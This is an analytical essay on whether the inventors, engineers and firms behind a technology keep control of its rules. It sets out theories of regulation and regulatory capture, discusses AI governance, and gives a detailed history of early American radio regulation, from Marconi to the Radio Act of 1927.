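# Do the Builders of a Transformative Technology Keep Control of Its Rules?

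## Who the builders are and what control over the rules means

The people who create a technology usually write its first rules. They choose the technical standard, decide who may connect and on what terms, and define what counts as safe, often years before legislators take an interest. The question of how long they keep that position, and who takes it from them, arose with railways and electricity. It has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that train the most capable systems also publish their own policies for testing them. "Governance" covers all the rules a technology runs by, including laws, licences, technical standards and company policies.

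Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gave a popular answer in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*. He wrote that innovators make the rules in times of technological change, because they see the future while everyone else struggles to catch up. In his account, this lasts until their rules begin to infringe on the public interest, when government oversight becomes important.

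Two episodes in American history do not fit that account well. In 1926 aviation's business leaders pressed the federal government to regulate them, and President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act that May. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's regulator, they believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. In January 1998 the pressure came from the government, when Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, made Jon Postel, the computer scientist who administered the internet's names and numbers, undo a change to the network's central address servers. Postel had seen no need for permission, and in an interview from the following weeks, the Los Angeles Times' *Net’s Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*, he said his office "never asked them before about anything".

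The aviation companies wanted federal rules, and Postel's change, according to his ally John Gilmore, had no effect on anyone's use of the internet. Neither is a case of innovators harming the public until the state stepped in. Whether builders lost control in either year depends on which builders one means, and control of what.

### Inventors, engineers, founders and firms

"Builders" means the inventors, engineers, founders and firms that create a technology and first bring it into use. Inventors work out the device or method. Engineers keep it running from day to day and often write the specifications that others follow. Founders start and run companies around it. Large firms later buy, outgrow or replace those companies.

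One person can belong to several of these groups. The historian of technology Thomas Hughes describes how Elmer Sperry, who developed a gyrocompass for ships before the First World War, rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line for a new device, so he set up organisations to make and sell his inventions himself. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, also generalises from the history of electric power that inventors, engineers, managers and financiers prevailed in successive stages as a system grew. His managers and financiers mostly belong to the large later firms.

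If different groups prevail at different stages, one group of builders can have control of the rules in the same year that another has lost it. In 1927, for example, the aviation industry had the law it wanted, while Orville Wright, the surviving inventor, was offered an honour. The head of the new federal aviation office offered him the first pilot's licence, but Wright, who no longer flew, declined and said he did not need a piece of paper to prove he had been first.

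The internet is a sharper case. Gilmore (2025), in *Jon Postel's papers*, recalls that the engineers around Postel lost their fight with the government, while Network Solutions, the contractor that registered domain names, kept its monopoly over .com. Gilmore was helping to set up a competitor to Network Solutions at the time, so his judgement that the company won should be discounted somewhat. Still, Postel could have lost while the company won, and a history that followed only one of them would misjudge how long the builders kept control.

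AI research has gone through a similar shift. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on technology and international law, notes that machine learning models of the kind behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. University researchers had lost ground to companies rather than to any state.

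The groups also disagree about what is sound practice. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, engineers at the chemical company DuPont wanted to cool the plutonium-producing reactors with gas. The physicist Leo Szilard preferred liquid bismuth, and Eugene Wigner recommended water, which the project eventually adopted. Hughes attributes the split to professional background and experience. When "the experts" are recorded as wanting a particular standard, it is worth finding out which ones.

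### Agenda, drafting, blocking, application

Control over the rules is the power to do at least one of four things: put a matter on the agenda, draft the rule, block it, or decide how it is applied.

Agenda power includes the power to keep matters off the agenda, which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called "nondecision-making". Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) described how dominant values, myths and procedures can confine public decisions to "safe" issues, and criticized researchers who watched only open decisions for missing half of what power does. The hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 may be a recent example. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for particular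 forms of governance. Her study gives good evidence of who framed the subject, but testimony alone cannot establish whether senators would have acted differently after hearing other witnesses.

Drafting means writing the text, including its definitions and exemptions, and whoever raised the issue need not be the one to do it. The origins of American aviation law show how hard it can be to separate drafting from raising the issue. The FAA credits industry leaders with pressing Coolidge for the law. Lee (2012), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, starts earlier, with Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, prompting the industry to work out answers to its own problems through trade associations, which would then cooperate with government in carrying them out. On that reading, a state official raised the issue and invited the builders to supply the content.

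Builders can block a plan by using a legal right, such as the right to sue, or by withholding cooperation that the technology needs to work. Postel described the second kind of blocking in his interview. Thirteen root servers held the internet's master list of addresses, and they all had to match. Universities ran some of them, and Postel was fairly sure that those would do whatever his office said. He had no statutory veto over a government plan, but he could make the plan very awkward to carry out.

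Application covers everything that happens after a rule is adopted: inspecting, interpreting, granting exceptions and punishing. Sometimes the drafter also applies the rule. William MacCracken, a lawyer and wartime flight instructor, helped write the 1926 aviation law and then ran the office that enforced it, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. More often, different people draft and apply the rule. Suppose a company that makes delivery drones offers a transport ministry a clause requiring operators to keep "a safe distance" from houses, and the ministry adopts it word for word. The company meant thirty metres, but the ministry's inspectors decide on a hundred, which makes most of the company's routes illegal. Although the company wrote the rule, it doesn't control how the rule is interpreted. If the ministry had instead written a strict rule itself and let the company's staff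 certify compliance, the company would have lost control of the drafting but kept control of the application, which may well be more valuable.

Displacement occurs when one of these four powers passes from builders to a state, a court or organised users. A company that takes a power from the engineers who preceded it does not count, because the company is also a builder.

Power over the rules is difficult to observe while everyone agrees. For Bachrach and Baratz, one party has power over another only when their aims conflict and the other party complies because it fears a sanction. When the other party complies freely, they call it authority. By that definition, Postel's long, quiet management of the internet's names was authority, and January 1998 was a test of power, which he lost. A long period without interference may therefore mean that builders were strong, or only that no government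 had yet wanted anything different.

A high success rate can also mislead. Bachrach and Baratz, borrowing the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions," point out that a president who sends Congress only bills it will like can see every one pass and still have no power over Congress. Similarly, a company whose proposals always become law may have trimmed them beforehand to suit lawmakers.

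### States, courts and users

Three rivals can take these powers from builders, each with its usual tools. A state's legislature can pass statutes that require or forbid conduct, and its agencies can use licences to decide who may operate. Hughes's comparison of electricity supply in London and Chicago early in the twentieth century shows how much statutes can shape a technology. From 1882 Parliament passed a series of acts that kept electricity supply within the old boundaries of parishes and counties. The engineers' professional institution protested that economic considerations alone should set the limits, but it lost the argument. Greater London ended up with 65 utilities and 49 different types of supply system, while Chicago had one consolidated network. Hughes's evidence suggests that poor engineering did not cause this fragmentation, since the small British stations had a reputation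 for excellent design.

Courts are slow to start because a judge has to wait for somebody to sue, but a ruling against one firm can set a precedent that binds its competitors. Courts can also weaken a regulator. In 1892, five years after Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee the railways, the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the courts had already limited the commission's functions.

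Users can boycott, vote and organise complaints, but they have the most trouble using these powers. Postel raised this problem with his interviewer, asking who represented the some 60 million internet users. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on technology regulation, gives the standard explanation that concentrated industry groups have more resources than the diffuse public, and that each group has more at stake in any given rule.

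### Losing control and capturing the regulator

A state can set up a regulator that formally takes over writing and enforcing the rules, and still leave the industry in charge. This is regulatory capture, in which a public regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Capture depends on whose interests the regulator serves, so it can occur even after the state has displaced the builders as holders of these powers. The term does not apply before a regulator exists, even if the builders control the rules completely.

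Richard Olney's 1892 letter to Charles Perkins, a railway president, is the classic text on regulatory capture. Perkins had asked whether to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney, soon to be US attorney general, replied that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". He argued that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would lean further towards the railways as it aged.

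Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it proves much less, because it records one interested lawyer's prediction and contains no direct evidence of how the commission behaved. Their own definition is demanding. Regulation, in law or in application, must turn repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry's own intent and action must bring this about. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply

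- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- evidence that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's profit from a rule does not by itself count as control over it. Every regulation redistributes income, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some.

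Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive overall. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Olney's railway commission may have been strongly captured, weakly captured, or not captured at all.

Other scholars define capture more broadly. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future* quotes, counts any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, the aviation leaders of 1926 captured the state simply by lobbying it successfully. The narrower definition is more useful for the question of control because it allows for cases where an industry gets the law it asked for and the public also benefits.

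The narrow definition has its own difficulty, because it requires a way to establish the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking at the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works well for capture in application, but badly where the industry influenced the statute itself. Section 2 of the U.S. Congress' *1926 Air Commerce Act* (1926) made it the Commerce Secretary's duty "to foster air commerce", so an official who favoured the growth of the airlines was obeying the law and would pass the statutory test. The test cannot settle whether Congress should have given one department the tasks of both promoting and policing an industry.

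*Law Proofing the Future* predicts that capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, and it names AI as a prime example. This is an inference from the industry's structure, and showing that any particular AI rule has met Carpenter and Moss's three conditions would require separate evidence.

### The questions for each case

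Five questions make radio, the telephone, aviation, nuclear energy and the internet comparable:

- Who proposed the rule?
- Who wrote it?
- Who could block it?
- Who enforced it?
- What changed the answer?

Each answer about who controls the rules needs a named group and a date. The term "the industry" usually obscures a disagreement between inventors and managers or between large and small firms. The date matters because the power to enforce rules may pass to a state decades before or after the power to draft them.

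Why control of the rules changed hands is the hardest question to settle, because accidents and scandals attract attention and slower causes do not. Postel's explanation of the events of 1998 involved no disaster. The internet had begun as a military research project, become an academic network, and then turned overwhelmingly commercial. Once companies were registering about 90 per cent of new domain names, people asked why university research funds were paying for the service. The National Science Foundation let its contractor charge fees, which made the contractor look like a monopolist. People then demanded competition, and the White House stepped in.

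## What theories of regulation predict

Postel's explanation of 1998 includes several causes. A theory of regulation has to identify which of them moves control from one group to another. The theory is useful here only if one of the histories that follow could prove it wrong.

### Why an industry would ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate to protect the public. He reasoned that companies have more at stake in these rules than individual voters do. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 for each of about 200 million Americans, too little for most of them to study the policy, let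 alone organise against it, while the oil companies had enough at stake to make lobbying worthwhile. Voters also choose a representative on dozens of subjects at once, so a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and wins few grateful supporters.

Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who then share the money. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also thought that the smallest industries could rarely afford to take part in politics. If he was right, the builders of a new technology would rarely get to write its rules until their industry had grown.

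The builders of a new technology may first face rules that others secured. When lorries began to compete with American railways, the railways fought back through state regulation. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Here the older industry acquired the regulation, which hurt the builders of the new technology.

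Regulation also changes who has influence within an industry. Stigler noted that political decisions give small firms more weight than the market does. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. So an industry can get the rule it wanted while its leading firm loses influence to smaller ones.

The economist Sam Peltzman amended the theory in 1976 by giving the politician a balancing problem. Let *V* be the politician's votes, which fall as the regulated price *p* rises and grow with the industry's profit *π*. The politician raises the price until the votes lost among consumers equal the votes gained from the industry:

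*V*ₚ + *V*ᵨ · *π*′(*p*) = 0, where *V*ₚ is the effect of price on votes and *V*ᵨ the effect of profit.

The first term is negative, so *π*′(*p*) must be positive, meaning profit would still rise if the price went higher. The politician therefore sets a price below the one a monopolist would choose. Industry and consumers each get something, and the split changes when either group becomes better organised.

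Peltzman's version allows for rules that protect people. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a Conversable Economist blog post on his later reassessment, reports his point that even these rules can favour established firms. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug works is expensive, and a large company can afford this far more easily than a small innovator. The same happened in banking after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, when many smaller banks left the business. A safety law can therefore strengthen the biggest builders even if they never asked for it.

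### Benefit and capture

Stigler's article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" is much stronger than his evidence. A largely sympathetic essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

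Carpenter and Moss similarly object that scholars in the wider literature assert capture more often than they show it. Stigler's own examples fare differently under their three-part test. The Texas and Louisiana load limits come close to passing. A lorry does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so protecting the roads cannot explain why the limit depended on the number of stations, and Stigler considered the railways' part in such rules beyond dispute. The airline board's record is weaker evidence. Refusing every new trunk line suited the existing airlines, but the board might have believed that too much competition would ruin the service. Showing capture would take evidence of what the airlines did and how the board reached its decisions.

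### Agencies that age and industries that close

Stigler's theory explains little about timing, since an industry strong enough to acquire a regulator could do so on the first day. The political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed a life cycle for regulatory agencies in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Reformers first struggle to pass a law, and usually get one with a vague mandate. The young agency then pursues the industry aggressively while the public is watching. As public interest fades, its commissioners need allies to defend their budget, and only the regulated firms are still paying attention. In old age the agency protects the existing order and works through a backlog, until a new scandal or law restarts the cycle.

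This theory predicts that the state keeps its formal power to write rules, while the industry slowly regains the power to decide how they apply. The prediction fails if an agency depends on its industry from the start, which is quite likely when a statute orders officials to promote the industry, as the 1926 air law did. It also fails if an agency grows stricter with age without an outside cause.

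Weingast (1978) explains capture by elections rather than the agency's age. In his "political cycles" model, producers dominate an agency when ordinary voters stop choosing candidates on the issue, and a captured agency can revive when those voters start doing so again. Bernstein and Weingast both expect lax regulation in years when the public pays little attention. They differ over an old agency that regains public attention, which Weingast would expect to recover even without a new statute.

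Debora Spar, a political scientist, identified four phases in the ageing of an industry in *Ruling the Waves* (2001): innovation, commercialisation, creative anarchy and rules. Pioneers enjoy the lack of law at first. Then commerce brings ownership disputes, incompatible systems and ruinous competition, and the pioneers themselves ask the state to impose order. *The Master Switch* (2010), by the legal scholar Tim Wu, describes a recurring cycle in which an information industry starts out open to hobbyists and ends up controlled by a single company or cartel, often with the government's approval. It stays closed until a new invention or a government action opens it again.

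Spar's pioneers want the state to end a disorder that is costing them money, while Wu's industrialists create order privately and win official approval for it. Wu's first transition is not displacement as defined here, because a company takes control from other builders. Both writers worked backwards from industries that became important, which makes a cycle easier to find. Wu built his theory on the telephone, radio, film, television and the internet, and Spar also drew on radio. Those histories can illustrate the theories but cannot test them independently, so aviation and nuclear energy make a fairer test.

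### Acting early and acting late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a timing problem for regulators in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Silicon Sovereigns* summarises his dilemma: control is easy in the early stages of a technology, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become costly and difficult. Collingridge's example was the motor car, whose early British investigators worried most about the dust it raised from untarred roads. People had not yet arranged cities around the car, so a government could have steered its development in almost any direction if it had known which one to choose.

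Collingridge's difficulty arises mostly because equipment and habits are hard to change. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) adds a political obstacle. Officials learn about a technology by watching people use it, but that use also makes the industry larger, so by the time officials know which rule they want, they may be unable to pass it. An industry's political strength depends on how many votes it can deliver, its popularity, its money and where its supporters live. Companies that enter the market first also enter politics first, and can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later entrants then have a reason to imitate them, and other designs go untried. This argument is best read as a hypothesis, because Callander offers little evidence for it beyond the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

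The economists Gabriele Gratton and Barton Lee go further, and argue that firms can cause the dilemma deliberately and without lobbying. Gratton and Lee (2026), in *Market Power Is Power*, start from the fact that voters can always change a law after a firm has made its investment. Suppose a product's side effects harm every voter by 10, and a firm can choose between two designs:

| | Cost per unit without a rule | Cost per unit with a rule that removes the harm |
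|---|---|---|
| First design | 50 | 55 |
| Second design | 52 | 70 |

If the firm builds the first design, its customers will accept a price rise of 5 to avoid a harm of 10, so they vote for the rule. If it builds the second, the rule would add 18 to the price, so they vote against it. The second design costs more than the first with or without the rule, but the firm still does better with it, because it produces at 52 without the rule rather than at 55 with it. This works only if the firm can pass its costs on and its customers make up enough of the electorate. Passing the rule in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the same voters can repeal it later.

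Theorists disagree about remedies. Callander suggests that legislators create an agency for AI before the industry becomes powerful. In a later article, Stigler expected single-industry agencies to be easier to capture than agencies with broad duties. Gratton and Lee doubt that delegation helps unless a constitution or another rule requiring a supermajority protects the agency's mandate.

### Rules that firms volunteer

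Firms can also keep control by offering part of what the public wants before anyone passes a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this for industrial pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (working paper 1998, journal article 2000). In the model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise, which means learning what the pollution does and which remedies would work, then agreeing on a joint strategy. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. The firms then produce and sell.

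Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and organising a campaign for it would cost 30. The campaign would leave the public 70 better off, so a voluntary scheme worth 70 is just enough to prevent it. Suppose an accident then makes the danger obvious and brings angry people together, cutting the cost of organising to 10. A campaign would now leave the public 90 better off, so the scheme would have to be worth 90.

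Firms will not always pay that much. If they would rather fight a law than offer a scheme worth more than 85, the outcomes look like this:

| Cost of organising | Scheme needed to prevent a campaign | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0 | Volunteer nothing, because no campaign will come |
| 30 | 70 | Volunteer a scheme worth 70 |
| 10 | 90 | Volunteer nothing and fight the law |

A modest fall in consumers' cost of organising leads firms to offer stronger voluntary measures, but a large fall can lead them to offer none. Maxwell and colleagues therefore doubt that governments should always subsidise consumer groups, since firms may then abandon a scheme that would have left both firms and consumers better off.

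In the full model, lobbying costs money on top of organising, so a scheme can prevent a campaign even if organising is free. Voluntary cuts also make consumers less keen on further cuts and firms more resistant to them, although total cuts still rise as long as neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. Each firm has an incentive to leave the voluntary cuts to its rivals, so preemption works in more cases when the industry can coordinate. Similarly, in experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter laws, most strongly when every company in the industry joined.

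The assumption that matters most for the histories is that a voluntary commitment is binding. Maxwell and colleagues had in mind cuts that a firm builds into its production process, which are harder to reverse than a published policy. If the public thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the firms will drop a scheme worth 70, the scheme's expected value is only 56, and the campaign goes ahead.

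When preemption succeeds, firms still write and apply the rules, but the public's ability to organise determines the minimum those rules must contain. Firms in a quiet period may be powerful or merely careful, and one way to tell is to check whether they tightened their rules when a campaign became more likely.

### Predictions for the histories

The theories clash most openly over accidents. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that an obvious harm usually arrives too late, while in the preemption model an obvious harm is often what makes a law possible. Both could be right if accidents give the state the power to write rules and the equipment already in use limits what it can write. The case histories can confirm or contradict these more specific predictions:

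- Stigler and Spar both expect builders to ask for rules themselves, in order to keep out newcomers or to end a costly disorder. A major law that the leading firms fought and lost would count against both.
- Collingridge and Callander expect control to become harder to take from builders as the industry grows. A state that easily took the drafting power from a large, established industry would contradict them.
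- Bernstein expects builders to recover influence over how rules apply once public attention fades, perhaps decades after a state took the drafting power. Weingast expects them to lose it again whenever voters return to the issue.
- In the preemption model, the trigger is anything that makes organising cheaper, such as an accident or newly published data. Company rules should tighten as a campaign becomes more likely, and may collapse shortly before a law passes.
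- For Spar and Wu, control can shift without any accident, through disorder in the market or the ambitions of a dominant firm.

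## Case history: radio

Guglielmo Marconi's company leased wireless sets to shipping lines, with one of its own employees aboard as operator. The company's rule was that its operators could not exchange messages with stations that used a competitor's equipment, except in an emergency. Shipping lines wanted the sets that could reach the most stations, which at the start of the twentieth century were Marconi's, so the rule gave them a strong reason to stay with him.

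### Marconi and the Berlin conventions

In 1902 a Marconi station refused to take a message of thanks to President Theodore Roosevelt from Prince Henry of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, who was sailing home from New York on a liner with German equipment. Germany called a conference in Berlin the next year, but Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi's company, would not commit themselves. In *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*, the radio historian Thomas White singles out communication between different companies' stations among the disputes the delegates left unresolved. A second Berlin conference adopted a convention in November 1906 that required shore stations to exchange messages with ships regardless of which system the ships used. It took effect in July 1908, and the London convention of 1912 extended the duty to ships calling each other.

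Marconi's company fought this rule and lost, which counts against the expectation that leading firms get the rules they want. Stigler's theory can still explain the result, because other firms gained from the rule. Germany's wireless manufacturers had merged into Telefunken in 1903 and needed access to Marconi's stations, much as the American railways needed limits on lorries.

Despite losing the rule, Marconi's American subsidiary dominated ship-to-shore traffic in the United States until the First World War. In 1919 General Electric bought it and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), with encouragement from the US Navy, which did not want a British-controlled company running American wireless. Kruse (2011), in *From Free Privilege to Regulation*, traces the property claims that broadcasters made in the 1920s to the pre-war wireless firms.

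### The amateurs below 200 metres

American hobbyists had transmitted on any wavelength they liked, and the navy blamed them for drowning out its messages. After the Titanic sank in April 1912, newspapers demanded action against "the pirates of the air", and that August Congress passed the Radio Act, which required a federal licence for almost every transmitter. The Act's fifteenth regulation, which *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (N.D. Illinois, 1926) reproduces, limited private stations that did no commercial business to wavelengths of 200 metres or less and at most one kilowatt of power. The government kept the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres.

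Engineers at the time believed that long waves travelled furthest, so the short ones looked worthless. The amateurs showed that short waves could cross the Atlantic. In December 1921 a listener in Scotland picked up their signals from the other side, and in November 1923 amateurs in Connecticut and France held a two-way conversation at a wavelength of about 100 metres. Governments and companies then wanted the short waves too, and the amateurs ended up with a few narrow bands.

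The amateurs kept those bands partly by policing themselves. In *Radio Gets A Policeman*, a recollection from the 1950s, Herbert Hoover, Secretary of Commerce from 1921, says he once asked the president of their association how it dealt with members who strayed. The president replied, "We just take the fellow out and beat him up." When federal control of wavelengths collapsed in 1926, the American Radio Relay League told its members to keep using only the bands they had agreed with Hoover. The next spring, a new federal commission refused to give broadcasters the band between 150 and 200 metres. The amateurs' good conduct probably helped, but the largest broadcasters also opposed a wider broadcast band because it would have made room for new competitors.

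### Hoover's conferences

In November 1920 Westinghouse, which made receivers, opened the Pittsburgh station KDKA to create demand for them. By the end of 1922 the country had 576 broadcasting stations, according to figures reprinted in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett 1990). At first the Commerce Department put them all on one wavelength, 360 metres, so they had to take turns.

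The 1912 law was written for telegraph messages between ships and shore, and it gave Hoover little power over broadcasting. As with aviation, he asked the industry to work out its own rules. In February 1922 he called broadcasters, manufacturers, amateurs and the armed services to Washington. They agreed how to divide the wavelengths and promised to accept his decisions as umpire, in his words, "no matter what the legal right may have been". He held further conferences in 1923, 1924 and 1925.

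Hoover had already lost a court case over his power to refuse licences. Intercity, a wireless telegraph company in New York, applied for a new licence after its old one expired in November 1921, and Hoover refused because he could find no wavelength for it that would not cause interference. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the D.C. Circuit ruled that he had to license every qualified applicant. He could choose only the wavelength, and had to pick the one likely to interfere least. A month later his second conference met, and his department used its remaining power over wavelengths to spread broadcasters over about 70 channels. The larger companies received the clearer ones.

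When those channels filled up, Hoover delayed or refused new applications despite the ruling. Anyone who wanted to broadcast then had to buy a station, and Hoover's department routinely let the buyer take over the seller's wavelength. The Chicago Tribune paid $50,000 for a station in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence instead, and in January 1926 the department told it that every wavelength was taken. Later that year RCA paid the telephone company AT&T $1 million for the New York station WEAF. Of that, $200,000 was for the equipment and $800,000 was for the channel, which no statute gave AT&T the right to sell.

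Towns also made rules. In 1923 Atchison, Kansas, where residents had attached about 300 aerials to live electricity poles, banned needless electrical disturbance of the atmosphere within the city limits. In *Regulation Before Regulation*, Kirkpatrick (2011) argues that such ordinances competed seriously with federal policy, and that lawyers such as Hoover's solicitor, Stephen Davis, worked hard to make national control seem inevitable. In 1927 courts struck down a local tax on broadcasters by declaring all radio interstate. Kirkpatrick shows that local regulation was an alternative, but signals that crossed state lines at night would have made most town ordinances ineffective.

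Hoover's success in regulating by consent made legislation harder to pass, because members of Congress asked him why he was bothering them when the system worked. Unlike the firms in the preemption model, the leading broadcasters wanted a law. By their fourth conference, in November 1925, broadcasters were asking for an end to new licences and to further sharing of hours. They voted against extending the top of the broadcast band from 1,500 to 2,000 kilohertz (kHz), which would have increased the number of frequencies by about half. Their new trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters, proposed that licences depend on the needs of the public, with "due consideration" for existing stations.

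### The Zenith ruling and the breakdown

Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, had a licence to broadcast for two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. Zenith moved to another wavelength and broadcast outside its hours, and the government prosecuted it. In April 1926 the federal district court in northern Illinois acquitted the company. Judge James Wilkerson found that Congress had given the secretary of commerce no power to add restrictions of his own. He asked what standard Congress had set to guide the secretary in dividing time between Zenith and General Electric, if it had meant to give him that power.

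Hoover did not appeal. He asked for the Justice Department's view, and on 8 July the acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed with the Chicago judge. Stations could now choose their own wavelength, power and hours, and Hoover still had to license everyone who applied.

In 1926 there was no room for new stations. According to Goodman's *The Radio Act of 1927 as a Product of Progressivism*, 536 broadcasting stations shared 89 wavelengths that year, and another 425 applications were waiting. If distance and limits on power allowed six stations per wavelength, the country had room for 534. About 75 new stations opened between July and December, according to a press report that Hazlett quotes, and about as many changed wavelength. Listeners heard whistles because two transmitters on nearly the same frequency produce a tone equal to the difference between them. Stations at 800 kHz and 801.2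 kHz, for example, make a steady whistle of 1,200 cycles a second.

Broadcasters also went to the state courts. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, the Chicago Tribune's station WGN sued the owner of a station that had moved to a nearby frequency. The newcomer argued that 40 kHz of separation was enough and blamed the remaining interference on listeners' cheap receivers. In November 1926 Judge Francis Wilson ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kHz away until a final hearing. He compared a wavelength to water rights and to a trade name, which becomes property once a business has made it known to the public. He reasoned that WGN had the better claim because it had come first and spent money building an audience.

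The trade magazine Radio Broadcast (1927) called this "a most acceptable precedent", though it noted that WGN had won in a court of limited jurisdiction. A New York station promptly hired a former mayor to bring a similar suit.

### The Radio Act and General Order 40

In December 1926 Congress passed a resolution requiring licence holders to sign away any claim to own a wavelength. President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created a Federal Radio Commission with five members, one from each region of the country, and let it issue licences of up to three years if "public interest, convenience, or necessity" would be served. That phrase supplied the standard that Judge Wilkerson had found missing, and was close to the wording the broadcasters had proposed in 1925.

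Congress had taken over the drafting, although the industry had supplied much of the content. RCA and the National Association of Broadcasters backed a bill by Representative Wallace White that left licensing with Hoover's department, but they lost on that point. The commission came from a rival bill by Senator Clarence Dill, which universities and other non-commercial broadcasters supported. Hoover left this out when he later claimed that Congress had passed the law his department recommended.

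The change of regulator mattered less than Dill's supporters hoped. One of the first commissioners ran a Minneapolis station and another edited a radio trade magazine. The commission first sent stations back to the wavelengths Hoover's department had assigned them, and in April 1927 it refused to widen the broadcast band.

The Federal Radio Commission's main plan was General Order 40, issued in August 1928, which relied heavily on advice from radio engineers, among them J. H. Dellinger of the federal Bureau of Standards. At night the upper atmosphere reflects broadcast signals back to earth, so two distant stations on one frequency can produce a whistle hundreds of miles from either, far beyond the range at which listeners can follow either programme. The engineers concluded that remote farms would get good reception at night only from a "clear channel", a frequency with one powerful station.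 The order set aside 40 of the 90 channels available to American stations as clear channels, eight for each region, and most other stations had to share the rest.

Although this reasoning did not mention commerce, it implied that a clear channel was wasted on a station that could not afford a powerful transmitter or fill the evening with programmes. The commission favoured applicants with better equipment, more money, skilled staff and continuous service, and when claims were equal it preferred the station with the longest record. A college that broadcast ten hours a week left its frequency idle for the other 158, so it did badly on every measure except perhaps age. In the early years licences lasted only months, so a small station had to keep defending its place against rivals who could pay consulting engineers and lawyers to argue that they would use the frequency better.

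The number of operating educational stations fell from 98 in 1927, about 13 per cent of all stations, to 43 in 1933, about 7 per cent. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about a fifth, from roughly 750 to roughly 610. General Order 40 probably does not explain all of the decline in educational stations. Some 151 colleges and universities had received licences by the end of 1924, which suggests that many had given up before the commission existed, and the Depression would have closed others. Hazlett blames crowded channels, scarce hours and financial losses, and the commission contributed to at least the first two.

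Engineers therefore gained influence just as most other builders lost it. Under Hoover they had advised companies and conferences, but after 1927 a standard of good service shared by public and company engineers determined who could broadcast. It is hard to tell from the order whether they saw applying this standard as a choice between kinds of broadcaster.

### Why Congress rejected property in frequencies

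For decades the standard account was that private broadcasting had produced chaos and Congress had fixed it. The Supreme Court endorsed that view in 1943, when Justice Felix Frankfurter compared radio regulation to traffic control. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase objected that scarcity does not set radio frequencies apart, because nearly every resource is scarce. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same plot, for example, and society handles this by giving someone the right to the land. The government could have defined rights to frequencies and auctioned them, and Coase thought Congress had simply failed to understand this.

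Hazlett argues that Congress fully understood it. Senators heard evidence in early 1926 that stations were being sold with their wavelengths, and Senator James Couzens objected that whoever bought the apparatus controlled the situation. Hazlett adds that Hoover had wanted a law since 1922, long before the breakdown, and then passed up chances to end it by not appealing the Zenith ruling and not calling a conference in 1926, though broadcasters urged him to coordinate them. The *Oak Leaves* ruling then offered a solution that needed no federal licensing, and within weeks Congress moved to extinguish the claims the ruling recognised. In Hazlett's account, established broadcasters got protection from newcomers, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. *Reason* magazine made the same case in 2024, quoting Dill's statement that the aim was "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths".

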